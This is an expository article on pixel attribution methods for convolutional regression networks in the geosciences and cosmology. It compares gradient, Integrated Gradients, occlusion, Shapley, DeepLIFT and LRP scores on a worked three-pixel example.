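# Attribution heatmaps for convolutional regression networks on scientific images

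## What a heatmap for a regression network is meant to show

A convolutional regression network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a continuous quantity, usually one with a physical unit. Meteorologists train such networks to count the lightning flashes in a satellite image, and cosmologists train them to estimate the density of matter in the universe from maps of the sky. A trained network can have millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from them why a particular image gave a particular answer. An attribution map, or heatmap, is an attempt to explain one prediction after the fact. It is an array that scores each pixel for its part in that prediction, and researchers usually display the scores as colours.

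Most methods for making these maps were developed for classifiers, networks that sort photographs into classes such as "cat" or "horse". Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that regression dominates the geosciences, yet there is little guidance on how to interpret explanations of regression models. The calculations carry over to regression fairly easily, but it is less obvious what the resulting scores mean.

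### The parts of a convolutional regressor

A convolution layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the window by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The sum then goes through an activation function σ. Chase, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II*, write the new value at one position as

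$$p'_{x,y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\,p_{i,j} + b\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the pixels under the window. Training sets the weights $w$ and the bias $b$.

For example, a 3 × 3 kernel might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, with a bias of −5. Over a patch of sea at a uniform 280 K, the products sum to zero and the result is −5. If the patch's right column is 3 K warmer than the rest, the products sum to 9 and the result is 4. The usual activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the uniform patch gives 0 and the warm edge gives 4. Repeating this over the whole image produces a feature map, a new image that marks where the temperature rises steeply enough from left to right to outweigh the bias.

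Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block of values, typically 2 × 2, with its average or maximum. After pooling, a 3 × 3 kernel covers more of the original image, so later layers can respond to larger patterns without larger kernels. The receptive field of a value in a deep layer is the part of the input that can affect it. *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn, 2020) uses as its example a network that turns satellite images of 256 × 256 pixels into radar images. In that network, the receptive field grows to 48 × 48 pixels by the last layer. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field normally have far more effect than those at its edge.

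The regressor ends in a single linear output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's values plus a bias. No activation function limits the output to a fixed range, whereas a classifier ends in a function that turns the sum into probabilities. Real networks stack many layers. The network in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) has 18 convolution layers and 6 average-pooling layers, and it returns two numbers, each a property of the universe as a whole.

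All of these parts are either linear or, like ReLU, piecewise linear. Near almost any image, the network therefore behaves as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with weights that vary from image to image.

### Images that are not photographs

A scientific image is a grid of measured or simulated values in which zero can be an ordinary value, whereas zero in a photograph means black, which is often just background. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) uses maps of sea surface temperature in which each value is a departure from the seasonal norm. A zero on these maps is informative because it means the water is as warm as usual. On a map in degrees Celsius, zero is the freezing point of water, and the same map converted to kelvin has no zeros.

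The channels differ as well. A colour photograph has three, all recording light. The European satellite Sentinel-2 records 13, at finer precision than an ordinary photograph file holds. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) notes these differences in arguing that satellite data need their own methods. In simulated data, the channels need not represent light. Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues (2021), in *Multifield Cosmology with Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network on maps with 11 channels, including gas density, gas velocity, temperature, pressure and magnetic field.

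Neighbouring pixels in gridded scientific images tend to carry nearly the same information. If the sea is warm at one grid cell, it is almost certainly warm at the next, so training does little to favour one cell over the other. Two equally accurate networks can therefore rely on different cells and produce different heatmaps. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated too, but viewers read those heatmaps object by object, so it hardly matters which pixel of an ear is highlighted. On a temperature map, a reader may want to know which stretch of ocean the network relied on.

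Scientific images often contain no object for a heatmap to outline. Some do resemble a photograph with a small subject. *What's the Difference?* (2022) describes astronomical images in which most pixels are near the level of the empty sky and a few bright ones may carry most of the information. But Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues estimate the matter density of a simulated universe from a map of gas temperature, with an average error of about 3.5%. Matter density is a property of the entire simulation, and evidence of it can lie anywhere in the web of hot and cold gas, so a diffuse heatmap may be the right one.

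### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose that around some image the network amounts to

$$y = 3a + 0.1b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two pixel values, and that in this image $a = 0$ and $b = 50$. The output is 5. Which pixel mattered more?

Sensitivity is how much the output would change for a small change in a pixel. Here it is 3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so a map of sensitivities shows $a$ thirty times as strong as $b$. Contribution is the share of the output, measured against a reference, that a method assigns to a pixel. Against a reference image in which both pixels are zero, $a$ contributes 3 × 0 = 0 and $b$ contributes 0.1 × 50 = 5, so a map of contributions shows only $b$. Both maps are correct, but a forecaster would use the sensitivity to find out what one more degree at $a$ would do and the contribution to find out where today's output of 5 came from.

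Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, write the contribution for any linear model as

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

the weight of pixel $i$ times the distance of that pixel from its value $\tilde{x}_i$ in the reference. The sensitivities of a linear model are just the weights, the same for every image. The contributions change with the image.

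Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) observe in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has the units of the output. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres, for example, the contributions of its temperature and pressure channels are both in millimetres and can be added. The sensitivities can't be added, because one is in millimetres per kelvin and the other in millimetres per pascal.

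For curved functions, sensitivity and contribution can disagree completely. The example in that paper is $y = \sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at (0, 0). The slope is 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $x_1$, but the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1. (These contributions are measured from an output of zero. Measured from the output at (0, 0), which is already 1, there is nothing to explain.) The same mismatch can occur where a ReLU network is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) considers a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On the level part the slope is zero, so a sensitivity map gives the input no score, even though moving the input from the reference raised the output.

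In the linear example, the contributions, 0 and 5, add up to the output. When pixel scores add up to the quantity being explained, the property is called conservation, or sometimes completeness, efficiency or summation to delta. That quantity is the difference between the prediction and the output at the reference. If the formula were $y = 3a + 0.1b + 2$, for example, the output would be 7, but the pixels would still contribute 0 and 5. The remaining 2 is the output at the reference, which isn't attributed to any pixel.

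Conservation is a weak guarantee by itself. Letzgus and colleagues note that anyone can rescale any method's scores to give the right total. Scores of 5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ would also add up. A correct total also doesn't make the subtotals correct. If a pooling step passes on the larger of two neighbouring pixels, both equal to 5, a method that treats them alike gives each a score of 2.5. The sum is right, but setting either pixel to zero changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows more generally that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the methods it compares gives scores that match the effect of removing every possible group of pixels. So a scientist who treats the summed scores over the North Atlantic as that region's effect on the forecast is assuming more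 than conservation guarantees.

### From classes to quantities

A classifier has a natural reference point at its decision boundary, where the prediction changes from "cat" to "not cat", and a heatmap can explain how far the image lies from that boundary. A predicted temperature of 14 °C has no such boundary near it. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user must therefore supply a reference value as part of the question, for example by asking why the model predicts an energy of 2,500 kJ/mol rather than 1,000. They illustrate this with an auction in which the highest bid sets the price and two people bid 1,100 and 900. The two bidders share the credit for the price about equally if it is measured from zero, but only the higher bidder contributes if it is measured from the seller's base price of 1,000.

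Researchers sometimes recast regression as classification, which discards information about amounts. If the classifier predicts only whether the price exceeds 1,000, many functions share its decision boundary. The functions $P$, $P^2/1000$ and $\tanh(P - 1000) + 1000$, where $P$ is the price, all cross 1,000 at the same place, but at $P = 1{,}100$ they exceed it by 100, 210 and 1. A classifier's heatmap does not distinguish between these functions, so it cannot show how much each bidder added.

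Tests of heatmaps for classifiers often check only whether the right features rank near the top. This is not enough for regression, where a negative score means that a pixel lowered the prediction by some amount. Letzgus and colleagues show this with a network that estimates age from portraits. When the prediction for a 96-year-old is explained relative to a reference age of 80, positive scores are concentrated around the eyes. For a baby and a reference age of 10, the eyes again matter most, but their scores are negative. The scores sum to roughly the predicted age minus the reference age, so each score is in years. Sensitivity maps don't give contributions in years, and neither do masks that only mark the important pixels.

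A classifier's probabilities give at least a rough indication of its confidence, as Higgs and colleagues note, which helps readers interpret the heatmap. But a regressor with a single output gives only a value, such as 14 °C, with no indication of whether the image resembles its training data.

### Faithful and plausible

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, and plausible if it agrees with what an expert expects. The distinction comes from natural language processing, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out the two terms and warned against conflating them, since a heatmap can have either property without the other.

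Chase and colleagues recount a well-known case of a network that recognised pictures of horses largely by a copyright notice printed on them. A heatmap that highlights the notice is implausible but faithful, and it is useful because it exposes the fault, which a more plausible heatmap highlighting the horse would have hidden. Mamalakis and colleagues (2021) make the same point using a picture of a cat. A map that highlights the ears makes sense to a person, but it doesn't prove that the network used them.

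Even excellent expert knowledge is a poor standard for judging whether a heatmap is correct. In their 2022 paper, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour, in simulated weather. Specialists had already outlined every river by hand, but the researchers declined to treat the outlines as the correct heatmap, because the network might use wind or moisture elsewhere on the map. This is a realistic possibility when fields are strongly correlated, since many regions then contain some information about the same event.

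Plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and bias, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which adds that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive people about how a model works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by overlap with human annotations, which rewards a method for matching the annotator's judgment. A team that tries a dozen methods will probably find one whose map looks sensible, and Mamalakis and colleagues warn against this kind of cherry-picking.

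If the physics is well understood and the network is accurate, a map that an expert approves because it matches the physics should raise confidence somewhat, but only to the extent that an unfaithful map would have been unlikely to match as well. An unfaithful map can match because many methods favour whatever stands out in the input, and in a weather map that is often the feature the expert has in mind. Keeping only the maps that experts approve also works against scientists who hope to learn something new from the network, because it discards the surprising maps first. Even a perfectly faithful map describes only the network, so if the network has learned an accidental pattern in its training data, the map will show that pattern accurately but reveal nothing about the climate or the brain.

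Faithfulness is hard to check directly because inspecting a network's weights is not enough to determine which heatmap summarizes them correctly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers studying language models rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, that results can vary by task and model, and that validation remains an open problem.

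## How pixel-level maps are computed from a trained network

Methods for scoring pixels can disagree even about a network small enough to write on one line. Take a regressor with three pixels and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3) + 5,$$

and the image (2, 1, 1). The neuron shared by $x_1$ and $x_2$ has the value 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the neuron for $x_3$ has the value 1, so the output is 2 × 2 − 1 + 5 = 8. For an image of zeros, the shared neuron receives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the output is 5. Measured against this all-zero reference, the pixels have a difference of 3 to share. The common methods give these scores:

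| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum | Cost for N pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | −1 | none (sensitivities) | 1 backward pass |
| Input×Gradient | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 1 backward pass |
| LRP-z | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion, pixel by pixel | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 | N forward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 3 | 20 to 300 backward passes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 2.67 | 1.33 | −1 | 3 | 1 backward pass |
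| Shapley values | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | about $2^N$ forward passes |
| LRP-α1β0, biases left out | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 8 | 1 backward pass |

Only the scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values add up to 3. Almost every method gives −1 to $x_3$, the only input to a neuron with no bias. The pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are harder to score because they share a neuron with a bias of −1, so they have no effect until their sum passes 1. They also interact, so raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the output when $x_1$ is 0 but adds 2 when $x_1$ is 2.

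### Reducing the output to one number

All of these methods explain a single number, but many scientific networks return several numbers or a whole field. Higgs and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. A researcher can map one output, such as the temperature at one grid cell, make one map for the sum or regional average of many outputs, or make a separate map for every output and then add up the absolute scores. The last option takes 65,536 maps for a network that returns an image of 256 × 256 pixels.

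Averaging the outputs before computing the gradient takes far less computation than computing a gradient for each output, but opposite effects cancel. If one more degree at some pixel raises the forecast by 3 in one town and lowers it by 3 in another, the gradient of the average is 0. Adding the absolute values of the two towns' gradients gives 6, which shows that the pixel has an influence but not in which direction.

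Contributions also depend on the scale of the output. If a network predicts the logarithm of rainfall, its contributions add in logarithmic units, so they become multiplying factors when converted to millimetres. A regressor that predicts a fraction, such as cloud cover, may end in a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show how this distorts contributions. Suppose the sigmoid receives $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference values are zero, where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but the inputs share the score and get 0.25 each, so the score of $x_1$ halves even though its value has doubled. They avoid this by computing contributions to the sigmoid's input instead of its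 output.

### The gradient map

The gradient map scores each pixel by its sensitivity,

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The computer runs the image forward through the network and stores the value of every neuron. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying by the derivative of each step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out the rules for the usual layers. A convolution layer passes the signal back through a flipped copy of its kernel. A ReLU passes it back only where the input was positive, and a max-pooling layer sends it to whichever input supplied the maximum. One backward pass gives the scores of all the pixels.

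Both neurons in the three-pixel network are on. Pixel $x_1$ feeds the shared neuron with weight 1, and that neuron feeds the output with weight 2, so the output's sensitivity to $x_1$ is 1 × 2 = 2. The same is true of $x_2$. The other neuron feeds the output with weight −1, which gives $x_3$ a sensitivity of −1.

Simonyan and colleagues justify using a gradient map by approximating the network as a linear function near the image. This approximation holds only for small changes. Each value in the map also describes the network's response to changing one pixel while all the others stay fixed. A single ocean cell rarely warms on its own, so a gradient map of sea temperature can be exact and still describe responses to patterns that rarely occur.

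### Why deep networks give noisy gradients

Gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered speckle. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps at the border between two pieces. Extra layers can multiply the number of pieces. For example, a layer with two neurons can compute

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12),$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Feeding the result into an identical layer produces two peaks, with slopes of 4 and −4. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, although the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Changing $x$ by 0.001 nearly always flips the sign of the gradient.

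Trained networks are usually smoother than this extreme construction. But the gradient of any deep network is a sum over a huge number of paths from pixel to output, where each path contributes a product of many weights. A small change in the image switches some of those paths on and others off. Researchers call the resulting loss of smoothness gradient shattering.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for such fluctuations in a real image classifier. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They conjectured that these local variations cause the speckle, but allowed that the scattered pixels might matter to the network. *Training Feature Attribution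 for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the speckle encodes real features of the model or comes from limitations of the method.

The derivative is correct for a tiny change from that exact image, so the speckle is accurate in that narrow sense. But it may reveal very little about the effect of a half-degree change, which is usually closer to what a scientist wants to know.

Methods that build on gradients have the same problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tested Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a form of LRP on Inception V3, a deep photograph classifier. All four often gave the wrong sign for the effect of removing pixels, and their maps were visibly noisier than those made by covering parts of the image.

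### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat S_i(x) = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \varepsilon_k\big), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The method requires $n$ backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and liked the results best when σ was 10% to 20% of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20%.

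In the three-pixel network, slight noise doesn't change the average gradient because both neurons stay on. With σ = 1, the noise switches off the shared neuron in about 8% of copies and the neuron for $x_3$ in about 16%, and the average gradient becomes (1.84, 1.84, −0.84).

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a smoothed version of the network. Taking absolute values before averaging invalidates this interpretation, because the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed network.

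The recommended noise level also comes from photographs. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they chose the level by eye, which favors maps that look plausible. Adding independent noise to every pixel turns a smooth pressure field into one that no atmosphere would produce. Scaling the noise to the range of pixel values can also make it far too large. If the brightest pixel of a gas density map is a thousand times the typical value, noise of 10% of the range is about a hundred times the typical value.

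### Input×Gradient

Multiplying each sensitivity by the value of the pixel turns it into a contribution:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the image (2, 1, 1), the scores are 2 × 2 = 4, 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × (−1) = −1. They add up to 5, although the true difference in output from the zero image is 3.

The excess of 2 comes from the bias in the shared neuron. While both neurons are on, the network computes the linear function $2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 3$. At the zero image, this function equals 3, and the pixels' total of 5 is the difference between 8 and 3. But the shared neuron switches off once $x_1 + x_2$ drops to 1, so the network's actual output at the zero image is 5. Input×Gradient therefore measures the change in output from 3 instead of from 5.

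The bias can also make scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 10 and then rises continuously, but the Input×Gradient score for $x$ jumps from zero to slightly more than 10, with −10 assigned to the bias. A heatmap shows only the pixel's score, so a tiny warming could turn a blank pixel into the strongest one on the map.

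The reference is always zero, even if the user didn't consciously choose it, so a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the gradient at the image with the average gradient along a straight path from the reference $\tilde x$ to the image:

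$$R_i = (x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde x+\alpha(x-\tilde x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The path from a zero reference to (2, 1, 1) passes through faded copies of the image, $(2\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$. The shared neuron receives $3\alpha - 1$, so it is off for the first third of the path and on for the rest. The average gradient is therefore ⅔ of 2, or 1.33, for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and −1 for $x_3$. Multiplying these gradients by the pixel changes of 2, 1 and 1 gives attributions of (2.67, 1.33, −1).

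These scores sum to 3 because the method adds up the changes in the output over the whole path, including the part where the shared neuron is off. The total depends only on the path's endpoints.

In practice a program averages the gradient at a finite number of points. With ten equal steps in the example, the shared neuron is on at seven of the points, and the scores are (2.8, 1.4, −1), which sum to 3.2. With a hundred steps the sum is 3.02. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends comparing the sum with the true difference and adding steps if they are not close. Between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though the paper used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

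Paths other than the straight line give the same total but divide it differently. The paper defends the straight line as fair because, among single-path methods, only this one always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have values equal to each other in both the image and the reference. Its weakness is that the intermediate images may be unlike any in the training data, yet the network's gradients at those images still count towards the average. For example, halfway from a zero reference to a map of matter density, every pixel contains half its matter.

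### Removing pixels one at a time

Occlusion avoids gradients altogether. It replaces a pixel or patch with a reference value, runs the network again and records the change:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } \tilde x_i).$$

Setting $x_1$ to zero in the example lowers the output from 8 to 4, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 6, and setting $x_3$ to zero raises it to 9, so the occlusion scores are (4, 2, −1). They match Input×Gradient only because removing $x_1$ brings the shared neuron exactly to its threshold. At the input (2, 0.5, 1), Input×Gradient would still give $x_1$ a score of 4, but occlusion would give it 3.

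The occlusion scores add up to 5 because $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. Removing both lowers the output by 4, but their separate scores add up to 6, so occlusion counts part of their joint effect twice.

Occlusion can also miss a joint effect. In the earlier example of two equal pixels in a pooling step, removing either one changes nothing, so it gives both a score of zero. This is a serious problem for smooth scientific fields, because a forecast may depend heavily on a warm patch of ocean but barely respond to the removal of any single cell.

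Larger patches help, but then the map depends on the patch size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that occlusion maps of a photograph concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. In the same paper, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of a handwritten zero, but pixel-by-pixel occlusion didn't. When the researchers blanked out pixels in order of score, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels. After that, following the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it faster, because the pixels in the middle mattered mainly as a group.

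Occlusion needs one forward pass per pixel or patch. A 256 × 256 image takes 65,536 passes for single pixels, or 256 for non-overlapping 16 × 16 patches. Versions that fill the hidden area with likely values can take hours for one image. Filling it with a constant value is faster, but leaves a rectangle whose edges may affect the network's output.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The method switches pixels from their reference values to their actual values one by one and credits each pixel with the change it causes. Because the credit depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders. As a formula over sets of pixels,

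$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big],$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ at their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in $S$ come before pixel $i$.

In the example, if $x_1$ comes before $x_2$, it raises the output by 2, and $x_2$ then adds 2 more. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, because 1 reaches the threshold but does not exceed it, and $x_1$ then adds 4. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 1. The pixel $x_3$ lowers the output by 1 in every order, so the scores are (3, 1, −1).

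Integrated Gradients increases $x_1$ and $x_2$ together in a 2 to 1 ratio and, while the neuron is on, splits the credit in that ratio. Shapley values depend on which inputs are needed to pass the threshold, and $x_1$ can pass it alone while $x_2$ can't. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a more extreme example, the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3) with a zero reference. $x_1$ is always smaller along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. The paper calls the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

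Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for individual pixels. Letzgus and colleagues give a limit of about 15 or 20 inputs for most problems, since 20 inputs already have about a million subsets. That is enough for a 4 × 5 grid of large blocks. A program can approximate the values for pixels by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which pixels can be added, but for a 100 × 100 image each order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

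The mixed images are a further difficulty because most subsets combine pixels from the real field with pixels from the reference, so the network must respond to physically impossible images. Some versions of the method instead fill the missing pixels with values that are likely given the remaining ones. Sarpong and Commey explain that this measures something different, namely what can be inferred from a pixel's value when its neighbours are correlated with it. The two versions give the same result only if the pixels are independent, which is never the case in a weather map.

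### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every neuron with its own value at the reference. A program runs both the reference and the image forward through the network. Under the Rescale rule, it then replaces the slope of each ReLU with a multiplier,

$$m = \frac{\text{change in the neuron's output}}{\text{change in the neuron's input}},$$

and works backwards as for a gradient. Finally it multiplies the result by each pixel's change from the reference.

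The input to the shared neuron rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output rises by 2, from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is ⅔. Multiplying the change in $x_1$ (2) by the multiplier (⅔) and the outgoing weight (2) gives $x_1$ a score of 2.67. The score of $x_2$ is half that, and the score of $x_3$ is −1. A bias is the same for the image and the reference, so it cancels and receives no score, and the jump at $x = 10$ disappears.

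These scores equal those of Integrated Gradients but take only one backward pass. The match is exact here because each path through the network crosses only one ReLU, and DeepLIFT's multiplier is that ReLU's average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of separate layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes, so the scores generally differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found the two methods highly correlated in practice, except in networks that multiply one feature by another. In those networks, DeepLIFT's scores may not even sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

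Its scores also depend on how the network is built. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

that return the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. A scientist who wants to know how the output depends on the image should find that uncomfortable, since nothing about that dependence has changed.

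Shrikumar and colleagues also propose a RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately and averages over the two orders in which they can be added. For min($x_1$, $x_2$), it splits the attribution equally between the inputs, as Shapley values do. It doesn't change the attributions in the three-pixel example, because both pixels contribute positively to the shared neuron.

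DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's multipliers to approximate Shapley values, typically averaging the results over several reference images. Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. The three-pixel network is a counterexample, because DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule returns (2.67, 1.33, −1) and the exact Shapley values are (3, 1, −1).

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

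Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction itself and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron divides the amount it receives, its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic version, LRP-z, neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + b_k}\,R_k$$

from the neurons $k$ in the next layer, where $a_j$ is its value, $w_{jk}$ is the connecting weight and $b_k$ is the bias.

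In the example, the prediction of 8 is the sum of 4 from the shared neuron, −1 from the other neuron and 5 from the output bias, and each receives that amount as relevance. The shared neuron's value of 2 is the sum of 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and −1 from its bias, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4, 2 and −2. The pixels end up with (4, 2, −1), the same as with Input×Gradient. These add up to 5, and the remaining 3 of the output is assigned to the two biases.

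The match with Input×Gradient holds for every ReLU network. Suppose that the relevance of each neuron in some layer equals its value times its gradient, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. If the neuron is on, its value $a_k$ equals the denominator in the formula, so the two cancel and leave

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

If the neuron is off, both its relevance and the gradient through it are zero. The equality therefore passes down from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) gives this proof, which also covers max-pooling, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reaches the same result. Both papers include the bias in the denominator. Biases break the equality only if the program leaves them out of the denominator, although Sarpong and Commey say that it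 fails when a network has biases.

The equality does not hold for other activation functions. A sigmoid that receives 0.01 returns about 0.5, so LRP multiplies by the ratio of output to input, about 50, where the slope is 0.25. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that such ratios concentrated the scores on a few pixels and made the maps meaningless.

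### Other LRP rules

Even with ReLU, a denominator close to zero can inflate the scores, since a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel may pass back large positive and negative amounts. The ε-rule adds a small number of the same sign to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the example gives (3.76, 1.88, −0.90). $x_3$ loses the largest share of its relevance because its neuron has the smaller value.

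The αβ-rule separates positive from negative contributions and passes back α times the positive shares minus β times the negative ones. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that setting α − β = 1 conserves the total in each layer. The common choice, α = 1 and β = 0, drops the negative part. If the program also leaves out the biases, the shared neuron in the example is the only positive contributor and receives the full 8. It passes ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, so the result is (5.33, 2.67, 0).

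This result misleads in two ways. The pixel $x_3$ lowers the prediction, but its score is zero. The rule also divides the network's output of 5 for a blank image between $x_1$ and $x_2$, as though they had caused it. Keeping the biases in the division would give (2.37, 1.19, 0), which doesn't add up to 3. Under this rule, every score also takes the sign of the prediction. If a network predicts a temperature 2 degrees below normal, no pixel can have a positive score, even one that made the prediction warmer. Higgs and colleagues warn that favouring positive contributions can distort the balance between competing physical processes, but say it may help find what drives an extreme event.

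The γ-rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(w, 0)$, which increases the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. Without biases, the example gives scores of (7.11, 3.56, −2.67) for γ = 0 and (6.10, 3.05, −1.14) for γ = 1. As γ grows, the scores approach those of the α1β0-rule. Letzgus and colleagues report that a larger γ makes maps less noisy and brings them closer to Shapley values.

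Practitioners often combine rules by using different ones in different layers. If the example uses the z-rule for the output layer and the α1β0-rule for the pixel layer, with biases kept in the division, the scores are (2.67, 1.33, −1), the same as for DeepLIFT. Swapping the two rules gives (3.56, 1.78, 0), so where each rule is used can matter as much as which rules are chosen. Advice on placement conflicts: Letzgus and colleagues recommend a larger γ especially in the lower layers, near the pixels, but Sarpong and Commey place the γ-rule in the upper layers of classifiers.

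The pixel layer often has its own rule. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses one based on the lowest and highest allowed pixel values. In a photograph these are black and white, but a temperature anomaly has no natural maximum, so the user must choose one.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes merging batch normalisation, which rescales feature maps, with the neighbouring convolution into a single linear layer before applying LRP. Merging leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the LRP map, because most LRP rules depend on how the calculation is divided into layers. To reproduce an LRP map, another researcher needs to know the rule used for each layer, how the biases were treated and whether layers were merged beforehand.

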